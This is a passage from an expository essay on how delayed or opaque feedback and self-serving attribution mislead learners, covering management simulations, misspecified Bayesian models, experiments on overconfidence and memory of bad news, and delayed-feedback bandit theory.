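| 12 | 82 | 94 |
| 24 | 58 | 114 |

The worse strategy produces more for eight months. Its first-year total is also higher, at 1,110 units to 1,032, and the better strategy's total does not catch up until month 16. An owner who judged each manager after a year would probably dismiss the one with the better strategy.

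The manager who pressed for more production also concludes that the workers had been slacking, because output rose as soon as she applied pressure. When output slips months later, they seem to be slacking again, and more pressure seems to be the remedy. Repenning and Sterman found managers who had come to believe that their workers were lazy and needed constant supervision, and that process improvement couldn't work in their company. The managers held these beliefs strongly even where they were false, and their experience seemed to confirm them.

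### Learning with the wrong delay

Rahmandad and colleagues tested whether cleverer managers could tell which strategy works despite the delay. They simulated managers who divide 100 units of effort among three activities and learn from the payoff. They made the problem easy. It has a single best division, the rule that sets the payoff never changes, and the payoff rises smoothly towards the best division from every direction. Four simulated managers, each with a different learning rule, had 240 periods to find the best division, or 20 years if a period is a month.

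| Rule | How it learns | Share of the best payoff, no delay | Cost of each period of error about the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Does more of what came with high payoffs | 94% | 0.7 points |
| Myopic search | Tries nearby divisions and moves towards better ones | 97% | 1.2 points |
| Correlation | Shifts effort to activities that rise and fall with the payoff | 99.8% | 1.8 points |
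| Regression | Knows the payoff formula and estimates its numbers from all past data | 99.7% | 2.6 points |

The researchers then delayed the effect of the most important activity by up to 16 periods, while the simulated managers kept assuming it was immediate. As the delay grew, all four rules eventually did worse on average than picking a division at random and never changing it, which earns 74.5% of the best payoff.

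The last column comes from a wider set of runs that varied the true delay, the assumed delay and the other settings. The most sophisticated rule still did best on average, but it lost the most for each period by which the assumed delay differed from the true one, because it used its full statistical power to match payoffs to the wrong decisions.

Many of the simulated managers also stopped looking for a better strategy. Rahmandad and colleagues explain how this happens with the example of a plant manager who expects an improvement programme to pay off within three months, when it takes a year. After three months output is still down, so he cuts the programme back and output recovers. He keeps cutting until machines break down often enough to hurt output, then eases off a little. At that point, doing either more or less improvement work seems to make things worse. He appears to have found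 the best possible balance, and he can't tell from his results how much more he could be producing.

*Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, 2009), the published version of the work, reports that all four rules reliably find the best division if the simulated manager knows the true delay. This narrows the claim considerably, because most of the damage in these simulations comes from a false belief about the delay. That belief is hard to correct, though. Economists, for example, took decades to agree on how long capital investment takes to have its effect.

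### A perfect reasoner with the wrong time lag

Li and Pei prove a related result for an agent who updates its beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require. In each period $t$ the agent acts and sees an outcome that depends on its action $k^*$ periods ago, but it is certain that the outcome depends on its action $k'$ periods ago. Economists call a model that rules out the truth in this way misspecified. The agent does consider the correct theory of what each action does, and every outcome carries some information about which theory is right.

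An agent who assumes the right lag would eventually choose the best action every time. Li and Pei show that in some cases an agent who assumes the wrong lag chooses the best action in only an arbitrarily small share of periods, however long the agent keeps learning.

Their main example works roughly like this. An agent repeatedly presses button A or button B. Each press leads to a green light, a red light or, rarely, a prize, and only prizes are worth anything. The agent considers three theories:

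| Theory | Pressing A | Pressing B | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 97% green, 1% red, 2% prize | 1% green, 98% red, 1% prize | A |
| "Mostly red" | 32% green, 66% red, 2% prize | 33% green, 66% red, 1% prize | A |
| "Mostly green" | 66% green, 33% red, 1% prize | 66% green, 32% red, 2% prize | B |

The results arrive one round late, but the agent thinks they are immediate. While it presses A, it sees a run of green lights, each of which doubles the odds of "mostly green" against "mostly red", so it soon switches to B. The next light still comes from A and is almost certainly green, which under the true theory should happen only 1% of the time after pressing B. This cuts the odds of the true theory against "mostly green" by a factor of 66, and it would take about eleven green lights while pressing A to restore them. The agent never stays that long. B soon produces a run of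 reds, "mostly red" becomes more likely, and the agent goes back to A, where the first light is again one that the true theory makes unlikely. If the agent gave the true theory little weight at the start and prizes are rare enough, it will probably spend about half its time on the worse button forever.

The mistakes occur only when the agent switches. If it repeated one action for long enough, its last action and its current one would be the same, and attributing results to the wrong one would do no harm. Li and Pei prove that an agent of this kind can never settle permanently on the worse action. The simulated managers often settled on bad divisions of effort, but Li and Pei assume that taking action A also reveals which theory of action B is right. Factory managers who follow one plan for years learn little about the other plans.

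This suggests that learners who are unsure how long the delay is should change strategy rarely and wait longer than seems necessary before judging. Li and Pei mention American states that relaxed their Covid restrictions in spring 2020. Three weeks later, cases and hospital admissions were down, and many people concluded that reopening was safe. Cases and admissions then surged six to eight weeks after reopening.

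### Crediting the steps along the way

Learners can sometimes judge their progress without waiting for the final result. Denrell, Fang and Levinthal (2004), in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths*, modelled an organisation that must make a long series of decisions and is rewarded only at the end. This is the credit assignment problem again, and their solution comes from the same tradition in computer science as Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959. The learner gives each intermediate position a value. When it first finds the exit of a maze by chance, it assigns value to the junction just before the exit. From then on, reaching that junction counts as a small success, so the learner assigns value to the junction before that one, and so on back to the start.

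In a maze of six junctions with three ways out of each, someone who guesses a whole route has one chance in 729 of being right. A learner who already knows the fifth junction is worth reaching can start learning from any attempt that gets that far. Denrell and colleagues found that partial knowledge was therefore very useful, even if it was only of a roundabout route. It was also fragile, because each step helps only if the others follow. Losing the people who knew one part of the route did severe damage in the short run.

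The factory manager could use breakdowns per week as an intermediate sign of progress, since they should fall before output rises. But a learner has to reach the final outcome at least once before it can value the steps towards it, and a manager who abandons every improvement programme after three months never reaches it. Rahmandad (2008), in *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning*, found that simulated organisations undervalued the early stages of long-term strategies and dropped those strategies too soon.

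Rahmandad also found that the difficulty of learning grows exponentially with the delay, because the learner's position includes every decision that has yet to take effect. With two options per period, there are 8 possible combinations of pending decisions when the delay is three periods and 1,024 when it is ten.

### Separating delay from complexity

The beer game combines delay with hidden information, time pressure and three other people's mistakes, so we can't use it to measure how much harm delay does alone. Sterman removed several of these other difficulties in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (1989), where one person made investment decisions for a simulated economy with full information and no time limit. People still produced large cycles and neglected investments already under way. But the economy amplified their decisions, so delay was still not the only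 difficulty they faced.

*A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989) listed delay as one of many features of such tasks that could affect people's decisions, and called for systematic study of how these features interact. Diehl and Sterman followed this up in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (1995), varying the length of the delays and the strength of the side effects of people's own decisions in one inventory task. People did worse as either increased, which is better evidence that delay itself matters.

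*Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* describes a later experiment that compared delay with noise, using a simulated service firm with two workable strategies. The "low road" keeps wages and skills low and pays quickly. The "high road" invests in staff and is 50% more profitable in the end, but costs money first. The 249 participants practised for four rounds of 24 simulated quarters, then chose a final strategy. Longer delays made them more likely to choose the low road. Noise had no clear effect on which strategy they chose, but when delays were short it reduced their performance by a little less than half as much as long delays did. It made little further difference when delays were already long.

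These results support the view, with two reservations. Delay, noise and the participants' backgrounds together explained only 7% of the variation in performance. Practice also lasted 24 quarters whatever the delay, so people with long delays saw the full results of fewer decisions. Some of the harm may have come from seeing too few results, which more time would have fixed.

The cleanest test is *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback* (Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich, 2026), in which people chose repeatedly between colours or patterns worth different numbers of points. Each choice earned two amounts, one shown immediately and the other after the next choice. An option worth 14 points might show about 9 immediately and 5 later, or the reverse. Both amounts counted equally towards a payment at the end of the session, so impatience gave people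 no reason to favour the first. The display also showed clearly which choice had earned each amount.

People gave the immediate amount 2.4 times as much weight as the delayed one in the first study, and 1.4 times as much in the second. In the first study, they picked the better option 88% of the time when it showed more of its points immediately, and 53% of the time when it showed more of them late. So a delay lasting only one choice can distort learning even when nothing is hidden. Not everyone showed the bias, since a model with one learning rate for both amounts fitted about half of the participants better.

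Practice did not cure the bias, which grew over the 105 choices. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, Paich and Sterman (1993) had people manage a simulated new product several times. Their average results improved, but strong feedback effects hurt them as much at the end as at the beginning. Professional experience may even be a disadvantage. In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, Rahmandad and Gary (2020) found that long delays drew experienced managers, like everyone else, towards quick returns. The managers also trusted their existing beliefs more, so they did worse than the general public when the simulated firm didn't fit those beliefs.

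Showing people the information also doesn't seem to be enough. Beer game players kept a written record of their orders and still neglected most of them. In Cotet and colleagues' first study, both amounts stayed on the screen during the next choice, yet the bias was larger than in the second study, where the amounts disappeared. The studies differed in other ways, so the display may not be the reason. Eye-tracking gave no sign that the people who looked longest at the immediate amounts were the most biased.

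A formula that counts pending orders does far better, as the $204 benchmark shows, and a firm can easily build one into its ordering software. Sterman doubts that managers in real firms forget what they have on order. He expects the trouble to arise between firms. A developer who sees a shortage of offices knows about her own half-finished building but not her competitors', and the buildings all open at once.

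## The view that learners explain outcomes in their own favour

Factory managers credit the wrong decision partly because the effects of their decisions arrive late. But people can also learn the wrong thing from immediate results, because they still have to judge how much of each result came from their own ability and how much from luck, colleagues or the market. Psychologists have found that people tend to credit themselves for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures, a habit known as self-serving attribution.

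Researchers disagree about why learners explain outcomes in their own favour. Some economists assume only that a learner starts with too high an opinion of her ability and then reasons correctly from it. Others think that she wants to keep this opinion and handles the evidence in ways that protect it.

### A false belief that stays fixed

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, model a learner who is certain of a wrong figure for her own ability and uses each result to learn about her circumstances instead. Suppose she manages a team whose monthly output is

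$$\text{output} = a + \varphi - 0.1\,(e-\varphi)^2.$$

Here $a$ is her ability, $\varphi$ is the conditions she works in (the quality of her team), and $e$ is how much work she delegates. Output is highest when $e=\varphi$, so she should delegate more to a better team. Her true ability is 4 and conditions are 10, so she can produce 14 a month by delegating 10.

She believes that her ability is 6. At first she judges her team correctly, delegates 10 and expects an output of 16, but gets 14. As she never doubts her own ability, she decides that the team must be worse than she thought. Her new estimate has to explain how someone with an ability of 6 who delegated 10 could have produced only 14:

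$$6 + \varphi - 0.1\,(10-\varphi)^2 = 14, \qquad \varphi \approx 8.29.$$

She now delegates 8.29, which is too little for the team she really has. Output falls to 13.71 when she expected 14.29, so she thinks even less of the team.

| Month | Her estimate of conditions, and how much she delegates | Output she expects | Output she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 16.00 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 8.29 | 14.29 | 13.71 |
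| 3 | 7.74 | 13.74 | 13.49 |
| 4 | 7.49 | 13.49 | 13.37 |
| Eventually | 7.24 | 13.24 | 13.24 |

She stops revising her estimate of her team at 7.24, because the team then produces exactly what she expects. That estimate is off by 2.76, while her estimate of herself was never off by more than 2.

This month-by-month version simplifies the full model, in which every result includes random noise and the learner shifts a whole range of beliefs slightly after each one. Each row of the table is best read as a long stretch of months in which the noise averages out. Heidhues and colleagues prove that the learner's beliefs almost surely settle at the same end point, provided that an extra unit of mismatch between action and conditions always reduces output by less than one unit. In this example, that holds for any mismatch below 5.

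The manager gets prompt feedback, and enough of it to remove the noise. But the feedback is opaque because a single output figure doesn't separate her contribution from the team's. Like Li and Pei's agent, who was sure of the wrong time lag, she has a misspecified model, but her mistake is about herself.

If company rules had forced her to keep delegating 10, her estimate would have stayed at 8.29 and output at 14, and she would have predicted that output correctly. She does worse because she is free to act on what she thinks she has learned. If the penalty for a mismatch rises by a fifth, from 0.1 to 0.12, her estimate ends up at 6.67 and output at 12.67, so her loss grows by about 75%. The higher penalty means that her mistakes reduce output more, and she has to think even less of her team to explain the result.

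Underconfidence does less harm here. A manager who puts her ability at 2 finds the first month's output better than she expected and raises her estimate of the team from 10 to 12.76. She then delegates too much, and the disappointing output leads her to lower the estimate to 11.42. The estimate settles at 11.71, with an output of 13.71. Her mistakes partly correct themselves because acting on too high an estimate of the team produces results that lower the estimate.

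### When learning defeats itself

A wrong belief about ability can also be harmless. Suppose the manager is choosing how hard to work rather than how much to delegate, and the best choice depends only on the sum of her ability and the team's. If she thinks her ability is 6 and the team's is 8, when they are actually 4 and 10, she still has the right total and makes the right choice.

Heidhues and colleagues show that learning is self-defeating when greater ability and better conditions call for opposite changes in the best action, or when the best action depends much more on conditions than on ability. Delegation usually fits the first case, because managers should keep more of the work the abler they are and hand over more the abler their team is.

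The manager could discover her mistake by experimenting. At her end point, she expects that delegating one more unit would reduce output by 0.1, when it would actually increase output by 0.45. But she has no reason to try it, because her results keep matching her predictions. Even a check of her entire record would give her no sign that her beliefs were wrong.

She may also leave too soon. If another post offered her an output of 13.5, she would take it, although she could produce 14 where she is. In this model, overconfidence can lead people to give up good work and then move repeatedly from one task to the next, though Heidhues and colleagues say they have found no direct evidence of this. Researchers usually expect overconfident people to persist for too long.

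They do find resemblances to their model in management research. In what two management writers call the "set-up-to-fail syndrome", a manager responds to disappointing work by controlling the employee more closely and assigning duller tasks, which demotivates the employee and makes the work worse. This spiral seems to fit their model, but it could also start with a manager who sees herself accurately and misunderstands how people respond to control.

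### How a learner becomes overconfident

Assuming that someone never doubts her ability is extreme, although Heidhues and colleagues cite truck drivers who persistently overestimate their future productivity. They also show how such a belief could arise. Suppose the manager is unsure of her ability, but forms an impression each month of how much more she contributed than the team did. In the first month she contributes 4 and the team contributes 10, so the true difference is −6, but she sees it as −2. She adds this to the output of 14 and halves the result, so she estimates her ability at 6 instead of 4. When researchers asked husbands and wives what share of the household chores each did, the answers typically added up to more than 100%, which is evidence of this sort of bias in ordinary life.

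Gervais and Odean applied a similar idea to finance in *Learning to Be Overconfident* (2001). Their traders take too much credit for successes, which leads them to make overconfident decisions and lose money, according to Hestermann and Le Yaouanq's summary in *It's not my Fault! Self-Confidence and Experimentation* (2019).

An example shows why the frequency of feedback matters for such a trader. Suppose skilled traders are right 60% of the time and unskilled ones 50%, and an unskilled trader starts out thinking she is equally likely to be either. Each correct call should multiply the odds that she is skilled by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each wrong call should multiply them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. One of each multiplies the odds by 0.96, so she slowly learns the truth from equal numbers of right and wrong calls. After 50 of each, she should put the chance that she is skilled at 11%.

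Suppose she gives herself slightly too much credit and multiplies the odds by 1.3 after each success. A success and a failure together then multiply them by 1.04, so the same 100 calls leave her 88% sure that she is skilled. If she multiplied by only 1.22, her estimate would fall to 23% after 100 calls and keep falling. Those calls would take about five months with one result every trading day, and over eight years with one a month. More frequent feedback would therefore correct her sooner if her bias were small enough, but would mislead her sooner if it were larger.

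### Why underconfidence can last longer

Hestermann and Le Yaouanq show that a learner can look self-serving even when she is willing to revise her view of both her ability and her circumstances. Suppose a project almost always succeeds if a manager and her employee are both skilled, and almost always fails otherwise. After a failure, a manager who is sure of her own skill will reason correctly from that belief and conclude that the employee is unskilled. A manager who doubts herself will reason just as correctly but learn very little about the employee.

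The pattern reverses if one skilled person is enough for success. After a failure, a manager who doubts herself concludes that the employee is unskilled, while a confident one blames bad luck. Overconfident people therefore don't always underrate their colleagues. In both cases, Hestermann and Le Yaouanq find that overconfident people overestimate the role of ability in their successes and underestimate it in their failures.

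Whether the learner ever finds out how good she is depends on whether her circumstances change. Suppose half of all jobs are good ones, and people succeed at these rates:

| | In a good job | In a bad job |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled person | 70% | 50% |
| Unskilled person | 50% | 30% |

Someone who succeeds half the time could be a skilled person in a bad job or an unskilled person in a good one. She can predict her results in this job well, but she might never learn which she is, however long she stays.

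An unskilled person in a good job who believes there is a two-thirds chance that she is skilled expects to succeed 53% of the time in a new job, so she leaves. Sooner or later she lands in a bad job, where she succeeds only 30% of the time and can no longer blame her circumstances. She then looks for a good job and stays in it. Her overconfidence harmed her, but only temporarily.

If a skilled person in a bad job thinks there is only a one-third chance that she is skilled, she expects a success rate of 47% elsewhere. She therefore stays in her job, where her success rate is 50%, when she could have reached 70% elsewhere. Unlike people subject to the hot stove effect, she hasn't given up on anything and keeps getting new results, but she can't learn from them that she is better than she thinks. Even people who start out confident can end up in this position after some early bad luck.

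This example assumes people care only about their next result, but Hestermann and Le Yaouanq prove that the same asymmetry holds for people who plan ahead. They suggest it could also explain why researchers rarely find underconfident people in field studies, since someone who doubts she could run a company will not be in a sample of chief executives.

Heidhues and colleagues conclude instead that overconfidence is the worse error, because their learner stays in one setting and never revises her view of herself. Overconfidence should therefore do the most harm to people who can't change settings, while underconfidence should do the most harm to people who could change settings but don't.

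### Laboratory tests

In *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022) turned the model into a guessing game for 171 men, most of them students at the University of Bonn. The men took an IQ test and later estimated how they ranked. Seventy-nine overrated their rank by an average of about 30 percentile points, 79 underrated it by an average of about 20, and 13 estimated it correctly.

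They then played six rounds, with four attempts in each to guess a hidden whole number between −10 and 10. After each guess they saw a payoff, which was higher if they ranked higher on the IQ test, if the hidden number was higher, or if their guess was closer to it. A disappointing payoff could therefore mean a low rank or a low number. The researchers handed out tables showing which combinations of rank and number fitted each payoff, so the men didn't need to do algebra. If a man overrated his rank by 30 points and never revised that estimate, his second guess should have been about 6 too low and his third even lower.

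In half of the rounds, the payoffs shown after the second and third guesses still reflected the first guess, so they gave the men nothing new to learn from. This is how far the average guess had moved from the truth since the first guess:

| | Overconfident, new feedback | Overconfident, nothing new | Underconfident, new feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second guess | −3.7 | −3.4 | +2.8 |
| Third guess | −4.2 | −3.0 | +1.3 |
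| Fourth guess | −4.5 | −3.0 | +1.3 |

As the theory predicts, new feedback made overconfident men's guesses less accurate. Without new feedback, their guesses did not drift downwards. Underconfident men overshot and then corrected themselves, while men who had judged their rank correctly found the number almost immediately.

The effect on overconfident men was about 40% smaller than predicted, because many of them changed their minds about their ability, which the theory rules out. Over the session, their average overestimate fell from 29 percentile points to about 17, and 18% of them ended up with an accurate view of their ability. When Götte and Kozakiewicz allowed for these changes, the model explained 73.5% of the variation in the third and fourth guesses, up from 52.3%.

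Marray, Krishna and Tang (2020), in *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?*, found a much weaker effect in an online experiment. They recruited 226 people and kept the 189 who passed their checks. Each person answered five sets of eight verbal reasoning questions, and a computer gave credit for half of the correct answers. People knew that the share credited was fixed, but not how large it was, and they saw only their total mark. After each set, they bid for a chance to take another test with full credit. The researchers used the bids to work out how many questions people thought they could get right, and from that, what share of correct answers they thought the computer credited.

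After the first set, the implied share was about 31% for the 149 overconfident people and about 76% for the other 40. The method would produce a gap even if overconfident people did not blame the marker, because dividing a mark by an inflated score gives a low share. A better test is whether the implied share kept falling. It was about four points lower after the second, third and fourth sets than after the first, but no lower after the fifth. In a statistical model that accounted for earlier beliefs, the estimated decline was about one point a round.

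Overconfident people also cut their time on each set by 14 seconds more per round than the others did, though this difference was barely distinguishable from chance. The underconfident group did not clearly behave as the theory predicts, but it was small and included people who had judged their scores correctly. Marray and colleagues suggest that their participants may not have cared much about being good at these questions, which would have made them more willing to revise their view of their ability.

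### Wanting to think well of oneself

Götte and Kozakiewicz tested whether caring about the answer makes a difference. Another 155 men played the guessing game with payoffs that depended on a stranger's IQ score instead of their own. Each man was matched with a stranger who had expected to do about as well as he had expected to do himself, and he estimated that stranger's rank.

The men revised their beliefs more readily when the revision flattered them. Of those who had overrated a stranger, 27% ended up with an accurate view, compared with 18% of those who had overrated themselves. Of those who had started with too low an estimate, 18% corrected it for a stranger and 30% for themselves. These differences are clear only after adjusting for the men's own test scores. Overconfident men also ended up about 1.1 further from the hidden number when the score was their own rather than a stranger's.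 But they made the same kind of mistake with a stranger's score, so vanity seems to worsen a problem that the wrong belief causes even without it.

Zimmermann (2019), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, examined how people keep a flattering view of themselves after bad news. Students in Bonn solved ten intelligence-test puzzles and estimated their chance of ranking in the top half of a group of ten. Each then learned whether they had beaten each of three other group members. These three were chosen at random, so students with the same rank got different news. Some students gave a new estimate on the same day and others a month later. Another group knew from the first session that they would estimate their rank again in a month and be paid for accuracy.

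| Change in the average estimate | Same day | A month later | A month later, with advance notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat two or three of the others | up 10.8 points | up 11.1 | up 12.8 |
| Beat one or none | down 14.2 points | down 3.8 | down 15.8 |

On the day they received it, students took bad news about as seriously as good news. A month later, the good news still had its full effect, but most of the effect of the bad news had gone. Students who had received no news showed no such change.

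Zimmermann then offered 118 other students €2 if they could remember the three comparisons a month later. 91% of those who had received good news could, compared with 50% of those who had received bad news. A quarter of those with bad news said they didn't recall, which earned nothing, although a guess might have earned the money. The students with bad news also remembered less about the parts of the session that involved the IQ test, but no less about the rest. When Zimmermann unexpectedly offered much more money for a correct answer, people remembered better, so they seem to have kept the bad news out of mind but not forgotten it.

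These students got prompt feedback and understood it. The harmful delay came between receiving the feedback and having to use it. People who expected to need the information remembered it, which suggests that feedback helps more when learners know that a later decision depends on it. Zimmermann also cites a study of store managers who remembered their negative feedback as better than it was.

People may also misjudge whether a result reflects their ability at all. AI agents face the same judgement when they write down lessons from their attempts. Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, using a version of the arcade game whack-a-mole. For stretches of about 28 turns, the game rewarded hits near the centre of the mole. In other stretches, it gave rewards at random. After every turn, players said whether they thought the result came from skill or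 chance.

The researchers analysed 51 of the 66 players, leaving out those who did no better than guessing or never varied their confidence. The players said "skill" more often after a success and "chance" more often after a failure. A little of this difference was justified, because they succeeded 56% of the time in the skill stretches and 50% in the random ones.

Okamoto and colleagues compared two explanations for the rest. Players might give successes more weight than failures (positivity bias), or they might overrate their own aim. A player who thinks a poor hit was good will expect a reward, and when none comes, she will reasonably conclude that the game is random. Both explanations were partly right. In the model that best fitted the players' answers, players counted hits as good at up to almost twice the true cutoff distance from the centre.

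Removing this inflated view of their aim from the model worsened its fit by 62 points on a standard scale, while removing the two parts of positivity bias one at a time worsened it by 19 and 38 points. Most of what looked like self-serving attribution therefore came from players reasoning sensibly from a mistaken view of their own skill. We can't tell from the experiment where that view came from, and players may have held it because they wanted to be good at the game.

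### Overconfidence in people who reason correctly

Overconfidence can also persist in someone who has no wish to flatter herself and no belief that she refuses to question, if her effort depends on what she believes. Heidhues and colleagues offer a second formula, in which output is the sum of ability and effort, multiplied by the return to effort. Suppose a student's ability is 2 and the return is 3, but she thinks it more likely that her ability is 4 and the return is 2. She can study for two or three days a week. Her net benefit is her output minus the burden of studying, which is half the square of the number of days. Two days would give her a net benefit of 10 on either account. Three days would give her 10.5 on the true account, but only 9.5 on the one she favours, so she chooses two days if she considers only her next result. Her output is then (2 + 2) × 3 = 12. The account she favours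 also predicts 12, from (4 + 2) × 2, so the result gives her no reason to revise it.

Because the two accounts predict the same output, the student can't learn which is right, even though she has considered both from the start. If she studied for three days, the true account would predict 15 and hers 14, and with enough results she could tell them apart. But she doesn't think a third day is worthwhile, because she has explained her results by a low return to effort, and so she works less than she should. Some economists argue that overconfidence is useful because it makes people work harder, which can be true when effort pays off more for able people.

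People may also stop trying to find out how good they are. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq mention a 2004 model by Zabojnik in which people want information about themselves when their confidence is low and avoid it when their confidence is high. Suppose 500 talented people and 500 untalented people take a series of tests, which talented people pass two thirds of the time and untalented people one third. Each person starts out thinking she is as likely to be talented as not, and stops taking tests once she is 80% sure that she is talented. All 500 talented people will eventually stop, and so will 125 of the untalented ones, after a lucky run. Because those 125 take no more tests, they will stay 80% sure that they are talented.

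Those 125 people are badly overconfident, yet nobody has made a reasoning error. The 625 people who stopped are perfectly calibrated as a group, since 80% of them are talented. Persistent overconfidence in some individuals is therefore weak evidence that they are deceiving themselves. But neither example explains why students in Bonn remembered good news better than bad, or why men there were more willing to lower their opinion of a stranger than of themselves.

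## The view that delay only makes learning slower

The learners described so far end up with false beliefs. Learning theorists ask instead how much delay harms a learner that handles late results as well as possible. They find that if the learner can match each result to the decision that produced it, and the world stays the same, delay does only limited harm to a good algorithm, which still finds the best option.

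### Bandits and regret

The simplest setting is a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A learner chooses repeatedly among several actions. Each pays a random reward, and the learner doesn't know the averages. It sees what its chosen action paid, but not what the others would have paid. Its regret after $n$ decisions is

$$R_n = n\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{n}\mu_{a_t},$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best action and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average reward of the action it chose at time $t$.

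Suppose the weekly learner from the first section can use either of two methods, which succeed 60% and 50% of the time. Each week with the worse method adds 0.1 to its regret. If it chose at random, it would lose an average of 5 successes over 100 weeks and 50 over 1,000. With a good algorithm, regret grows more slowly over time, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

To end up with accurate estimates, the learner must not give up on an action too early. A common algorithm, UCB1, scores each action by its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, $\sqrt{2\ln t/s}$, where $t$ is the number of decisions so far and $s$ is the number of results for that action. Suppose that after 100 decisions one action has failed both times it was tried and another has succeeded 49 times out of 98. The first scores 0 + 2.15 = 2.15 and the second 0.5 + 0.31 = 0.81, so the learner tries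 the first again. The bonus of a neglected action keeps growing, so the learner never abandons any action for good. All its estimates therefore eventually become accurate, which removes the hot stove effect.

### How much delay costs

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) analyses learning when results arrive late but the learner knows which decision each one belongs to. If each action's rewards are random draws from a distribution that never changes, delay adds to regret rather than multiplying it. The paper's method keeps a queue of unused results for each action and runs an ordinary algorithm on them. When the algorithm picks an action, it gets the next result from that action's queue. If the queue is empty, the learner keeps taking the action in the real world until a result arrives. Results from old decisions have the same distribution as new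 ones, so the algorithm runs just as it would without delay.

The extra regret comes from the actions the learner takes while it waits. It is at most the largest number of results outstanding at once, multiplied by the loss from a wrong choice. With a 26-week delay, the weekly learner therefore loses at most 2.6 more successes than it would with immediate results, whether it continues for ten years or fifty. Noise does far more harm, because measuring the difference between the two methods to within 10 percentage points takes about 190 results for each method, or more than seven years of weekly decisions.

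Delay does more harm when rewards can change in any way, including the worst possible way for the learner. Theorists call this the adversarial case. An old result may now be out of date, so the learner can't save it for later. Instead, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of an ordinary algorithm in rotation, and each copy decides again only after hearing how its last decision turned out. With 26 results outstanding, the learner needs 27 copies, each of which makes one decision in 27. If an ordinary algorithm's regret grows with $\sqrt{n}$, the total is

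$$27\sqrt{n/27} = \sqrt{27}\,\sqrt{n},$$

or about 5.2 times the regret without delay.

An opponent could hold the rewards fixed for 27 weeks and change them just as the first feedback arrives. The learner would then have made 27 decisions with no more useful information than for one. This argument proves that the extra loss is unavoidable if the learner sees the reward every action would have earned. Joulani and colleagues had no such proof for bandits, where a learner can use the 27 weeks to try different actions. More recent bounds, such as those in *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* (2026), add a penalty that grows with the square root of the total delay over all decisions. With a constant delay, the penalty keeps growing as long as the learner continues.

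For unchanging rewards, the proven bounds on the effect of delay have improved since 2013. In a linear bandit, each action is a list of features, such as an advert's length, colours and price, and the average reward is a weighted sum of them. A result for one advert therefore gives information about others. Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2023), in *Delayed Feedback in Generalised Linear Bandits Revisited*, proved a bound in which delay adds a penalty of $n^{3/2}$ times the average delay, where $n$ is now the number of features. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, removed the number of features from the penalty, as long as the delay doesn't depend on the result. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 100 features and an average delay of 26 rounds, the penalty falls from 26,000 to 26.

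### When results arrive without labels

An advertiser may see only the day's total sales, without knowing which adverts led to them or when those adverts ran. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) models this as a bandit problem in which rewards arrive after random delays and the learner sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive in each round. The factory manager with a single monthly output figure has much the same problem of slow, opaque feedback.

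Suppose the weekly learner alternates between its 60% and 50% methods, and the delays vary widely. It will see an average of 0.55 successes a week, however long it continues, and it can't tell from that average which method is better. Pike-Burke and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" for a passive learner with no further information. But a learner that controls its own actions can use one method for a long stretch, so that most of the rewards it sees come from that method.

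If the learner switches from the 50% method to the 60% method and uses it for 520 weeks, with results arriving 26 weeks late, the first 26 results in that period belong to the old method, and the last 26 results of the new method arrive after the period ends. The total is therefore too low by about 26 × 0.1, or 2.6 successes, which lowers the measured success rate by only half a percentage point.

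Pike-Burke and colleagues built an algorithm that uses each action in long stretches and drops those that are clearly worse. If it is given the average delay and the longest possible delay, and the longest delay isn't too large, its worst-case regret grows at the same rate as that of Joulani and colleagues' algorithm, which is told which action produced each result. If it is given only the average delay, the delay penalty is larger by a logarithmic factor.

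Learning at "the same rate" can still take a long time. In one set of simulations, the two actions succeeded 60% and 50% of the time, and the average delay was 50 rounds. When the delays varied most, a version of the algorithm that used their variance took about 250,000 rounds to eliminate the worse action. At one decision a week, that would take about 4,800 years.

### Learning before the outcome arrives

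Like the maze learner described earlier, a learner can judge its progress before any reward arrives. Temporal-difference learning measures that progress by changes in the learner's own predictions. When the learner moves from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ and receives reward $r$, it calculates

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $V$ is its estimate of a situation's value and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. It then adds a fraction of $\delta$ to $V(s)$.

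Suppose a consultant thinks she wins half the contracts she bids for, and knows she wins 80% of those for which she is shortlisted. When she is shortlisted, there is no reward yet, so without discounting $\delta$ is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If her learning rate is 0.1, she raises her estimate for new bids to 53%, months before the client decides. This update is also less noisy than one based on the outcome, because the 80% summarises many past bids, while a single outcome is either a win or a loss.

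Using one estimate to update another is called bootstrapping. It shortens the wait for feedback but also spreads errors. If the consultant's true chance after being shortlisted has fallen to 60%, she will keep raising her estimate too much until enough final decisions have corrected the 80%. Many systems compromise by adding up the changes over several later steps and giving the more distant ones less weight.

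### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Bootstrapping can make a learner overconfident when it also picks the best of several estimates. Q-learning, a widely used method, values a situation by the highest estimate for any action available in it. Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 0, and the learner's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54, so the learner overvalues the situation by about 1.54 on average.

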